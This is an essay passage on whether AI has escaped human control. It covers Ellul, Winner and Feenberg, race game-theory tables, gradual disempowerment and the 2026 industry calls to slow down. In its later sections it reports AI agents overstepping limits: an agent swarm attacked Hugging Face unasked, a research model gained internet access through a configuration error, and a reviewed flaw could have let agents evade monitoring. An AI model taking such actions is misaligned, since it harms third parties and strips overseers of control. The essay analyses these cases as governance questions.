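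Suppose the planning program heats a greenhouse with less fuel than a thermostat does. Growers who install it can charge less for seedlings, so their neighbours have to install it too. The programs then need maintenance, and growers buy agents to arrange it. After ten years, every greenhouse in the valley runs on software, though no grower decided that the valley should.

Ellul called technique autonomous because moral and political objections no longer changed its course. He did not think machines had aims, and he presented technique's autonomy as what would happen if people failed to resist, not as an unbreakable law. His account is weakest in its idea of the most efficient method, because a method is efficient only by some measure, and people can change the measure. A legislature, unlike a single grower, could make growers pay for the smoke from their heaters, and a different method might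 then be the most efficient.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, asked in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) why so many people experience technology as out of control. Part of his answer was drift, in which innovations have consequences that nobody intended and people mostly accept them without making any decision. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. For example, if the greenhouse agent were good at holding 20 °C and bad at anything else, the grower might give up the alpine plants she loves and raise tomatoes.

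Reverse adaptation misleads anyone who measures control by success. The grower now gets what she wants almost every day, but only because she has come to want what the agent produces. She is like the driver whose radio is stuck on a station she enjoys. To find out whether she still has control, we have to ask what would happen if she wanted alpine plants again.

Winner suggested occasionally disconnecting a technology to learn how much has come to depend on it. The grower could switch off the agent for a week in May to find out whether she still knows how to open the vents, which she could not learn from a year of steady readings.

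### Four views of AI

In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) classify views of AI by two questions: whether people can control it, and whether it carries values. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg had earlier used the same questions to sort views of technology in general into four positions, one for each combination of answers.

| | AI is value-free | AI is value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control it** | Value-free instrumentalism: AI is a tool that serves whatever ends its users have | Value-laden critical theory: AI embodies its makers' interests, and people can remake it |
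| **People can't control it** | Determinism: AI advances by its own logic, whatever anyone values | Substantialism: AI imposes a way of life of its own |

Ellul belongs in the bottom right, because he thought technique made efficiency the supreme value everywhere. Someone who says that AI progress is neutral and unstoppable belongs in the bottom left. This second view is "determinism" in the technological sense, which implies nothing about the laws of physics.

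Hipólito and Podosky, who defend critical theory, argue that AI seems out of control because of how power works in society, not because it is an independent entity. In their view, the serious dangers come from those who control AI and whose motives may not match the public interest. Talk of AI being beyond control hides this and draws attention away from how to govern it.

The warning is useful because a sentence like "The algorithm rejected your application" hides the manager who bought the software and decided how many applicants it should reject. But a company can have dubious motives and also fail to control what its agents do. Talk of losing control doesn't always distract from governance, either. In 2026, the people who talked about it most also asked governments to take new powers over AI companies.

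The grid classifies AI as controllable or not, and competition between companies also doesn't fit neatly into either row. Each company can control its own systems while none of them controls the outcome of their rivalry.

### A race that nobody chose

Developers often say that they would slow down if the others did, but that they can't do it alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. The following invented figures show how such a race can arise.

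Two firms share a market worth $100 billion. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. A disaster would cost each firm 100. A firm that goes slowly alongside a slow rival can therefore expect

50 − 0.05 × 100 = 45

The other cases work the same way. In each cell, the first number is the firm's expected result and the second is its rival's.

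| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slowly** | 45, 45 | 0, 60 |
| **Firm races** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

The firm does better by racing whether its rival holds back (60 rather than 45) or races (20 rather than 0). The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 20, although each would have got 45 if both had held back.

But in this game it is false that each firm would slow down if the other did. If the rival goes slowly, the firm gains 15 by racing. The most it can honestly say is that it would sign an agreement that bound them both. For the developers' usual statement to be true, a disaster has to cost the firms more. At 240 each, the figures become:

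| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slowly** | 38, 38 | −28, 32 |
| **Firm races** | 32, −28 | −22, −22 |

Each firm's best reply is now to match its rival, going slowly if the rival does and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. With these figures, a firm should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Two firms that both want to slow down may still race because neither trusts the other.

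The remedy depends on which game the firms are playing. In the second game, reliable inspection could be enough, because a firm that can see its rival going slowly has no wish to race. Inspection alone changes nothing in the first game, but a fine of more than 20 for racing would make going slowly the best choice whatever the rival did. Repeating the game could also help. If the firms choose again every year, and a firm that cheats can expect its rival to race from then on, the cheating firm gains 15 once and loses 25 in every later year. That threat works only if the rival would notice the cheating and a year's lead would not be enough to win for good.

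Which game a firm is in depends on how much a disaster would cost the firm itself, as opposed to everyone else. In this example, the dilemma holds up to a cost of 200, and above 300 a firm should go slowly even if its rival races. Liability law can raise the cost, though no company can lose more than it is worth. However, Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even where cooperation would clearly help.

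Competition can lead firms into a race that none of them wanted. But each firm chose to race, and markets, courts and investors created the incentives that made racing attractive, so the race isn't a case of technology following its own logic.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society even if no machine tried to seize it. Governments and companies have always needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers, which gives them a reason to take people's wishes into account. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the work. A state funded by taxes on automated firms would have less to fear from a general strike, and those firms could spend their profits lobbying for rules that suited them. Each decision to replace people with AI would look like a sensible saving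 to whoever made it.

On this account, people can lose control without anyone gaining it. In the earlier example, the grower gained control by letting a better program run the heater, so handing over a task need not mean losing control of the result. Kulveit and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the results gradually move further from what people want without any single decision causing this.

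*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. People who see their influence shrinking may interrupt it, for instance by voting for limits while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the competition driving the race also puts any country that limits itself at a disadvantage. But they don't treat the outcome as inevitable, since they call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

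Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether people keep their influence when their government depends little on taxing them. Many of these governments largely ignore their citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. This suggests that economic leverage matters, but that losing it need not end people's influence if other protections are in place first.

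A different reply is that humanity has no control to lose, because it never controlled its history. Nobody planned the spread of farming or the industrial revolution. Friedrich Engels wrote in an 1890 letter that people's wills obstruct one another, so the result is something no one willed.

Engels was largely right about history as a whole. Humanity has no single aim, so it could hardly control history as the grower controls a heater. But groups of people have controlled particular outcomes. Health workers eradicated smallpox by tracing outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them, and governments cut the production of ozone-destroying chemicals under a 1987 treaty. Such abilities are worth keeping, even if nobody has ever controlled history as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats control as something that individuals and groups can lose by degrees. It argues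 that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has long existed.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 tested some of these claims. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", the frontier being the most capable models. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that the world currently lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026).

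*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the signatories' request as one to prepare for future coordination. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is good evidence that many of the people who build these systems feel unable to slow down alone. It also shows that they aren't technological determinists, since asking for a way to slow the technology would be pointless if nothing could slow it.

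In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check what it does.
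2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Evaluators supply the inspection that an assurance game needs, but the dilemma also needs penalties, which would have to come from governments.

The heads of rival companies quickly agreed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back what they had developed. Governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins",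 and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

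The accord has no legal force, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The external auditors could help companies trust one another, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Fortune reports that Trump has since put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

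### What the pauses achieved

Two companies did slow down for a time. One of them, OpenAI, paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October.

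Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay gave the company time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, while smaller research projects continued. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models.

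These pauses count against the claim that a developer can't stop. Each company had the right to halt its own training and, by its own account, used it. But outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, shortly before that listing.

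Being able to stop training also does not guarantee control over what the agents do. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research disclosed in October that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

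A single company has much less control over the pace of the whole field, because the fastest developer sets it. Suppose the leading company is *l* months ahead of the next one and pauses for *p* months, while its rivals carry on as before. The frontier then slips by whichever is smaller:

delay = min(*p*, *l*)

A pause by the leading company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If the company is two months ahead, a year-long pause delays the frontier by only two months. A company that isn't in the lead can't delay it at all. Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, even a pause by every US company would delay the frontier by a year at most. The delay could be longer, because rivals who learn from the leader's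 models might slow down too.

A leading company can speed up frontier development by itself, but can delay it only for as long as its lead lasts. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Anthropic's plans did not stop Google. However, Google may have finished training those models earlier, and nobody knows what it would have done under a binding agreement.

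In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for such a law in the US, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with safety work exempt. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year in which each model helped to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. The wait limits how often models can help to improve their successors, but not how large each improvement is.

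Critics disagree about whether anyone should have the power to enforce this. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that the measures are too weak, because companies could game the risk reports and have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

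Governments can already do more than the companies' helplessness suggests. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Those decisions affected who could use the models but not how fast companies trained new ones, and they bound only companies within reach of US law. No company or government can yet control the pace of the whole field, which would require seeing what every leading developer is doing and being able to make any of them slow down in time.
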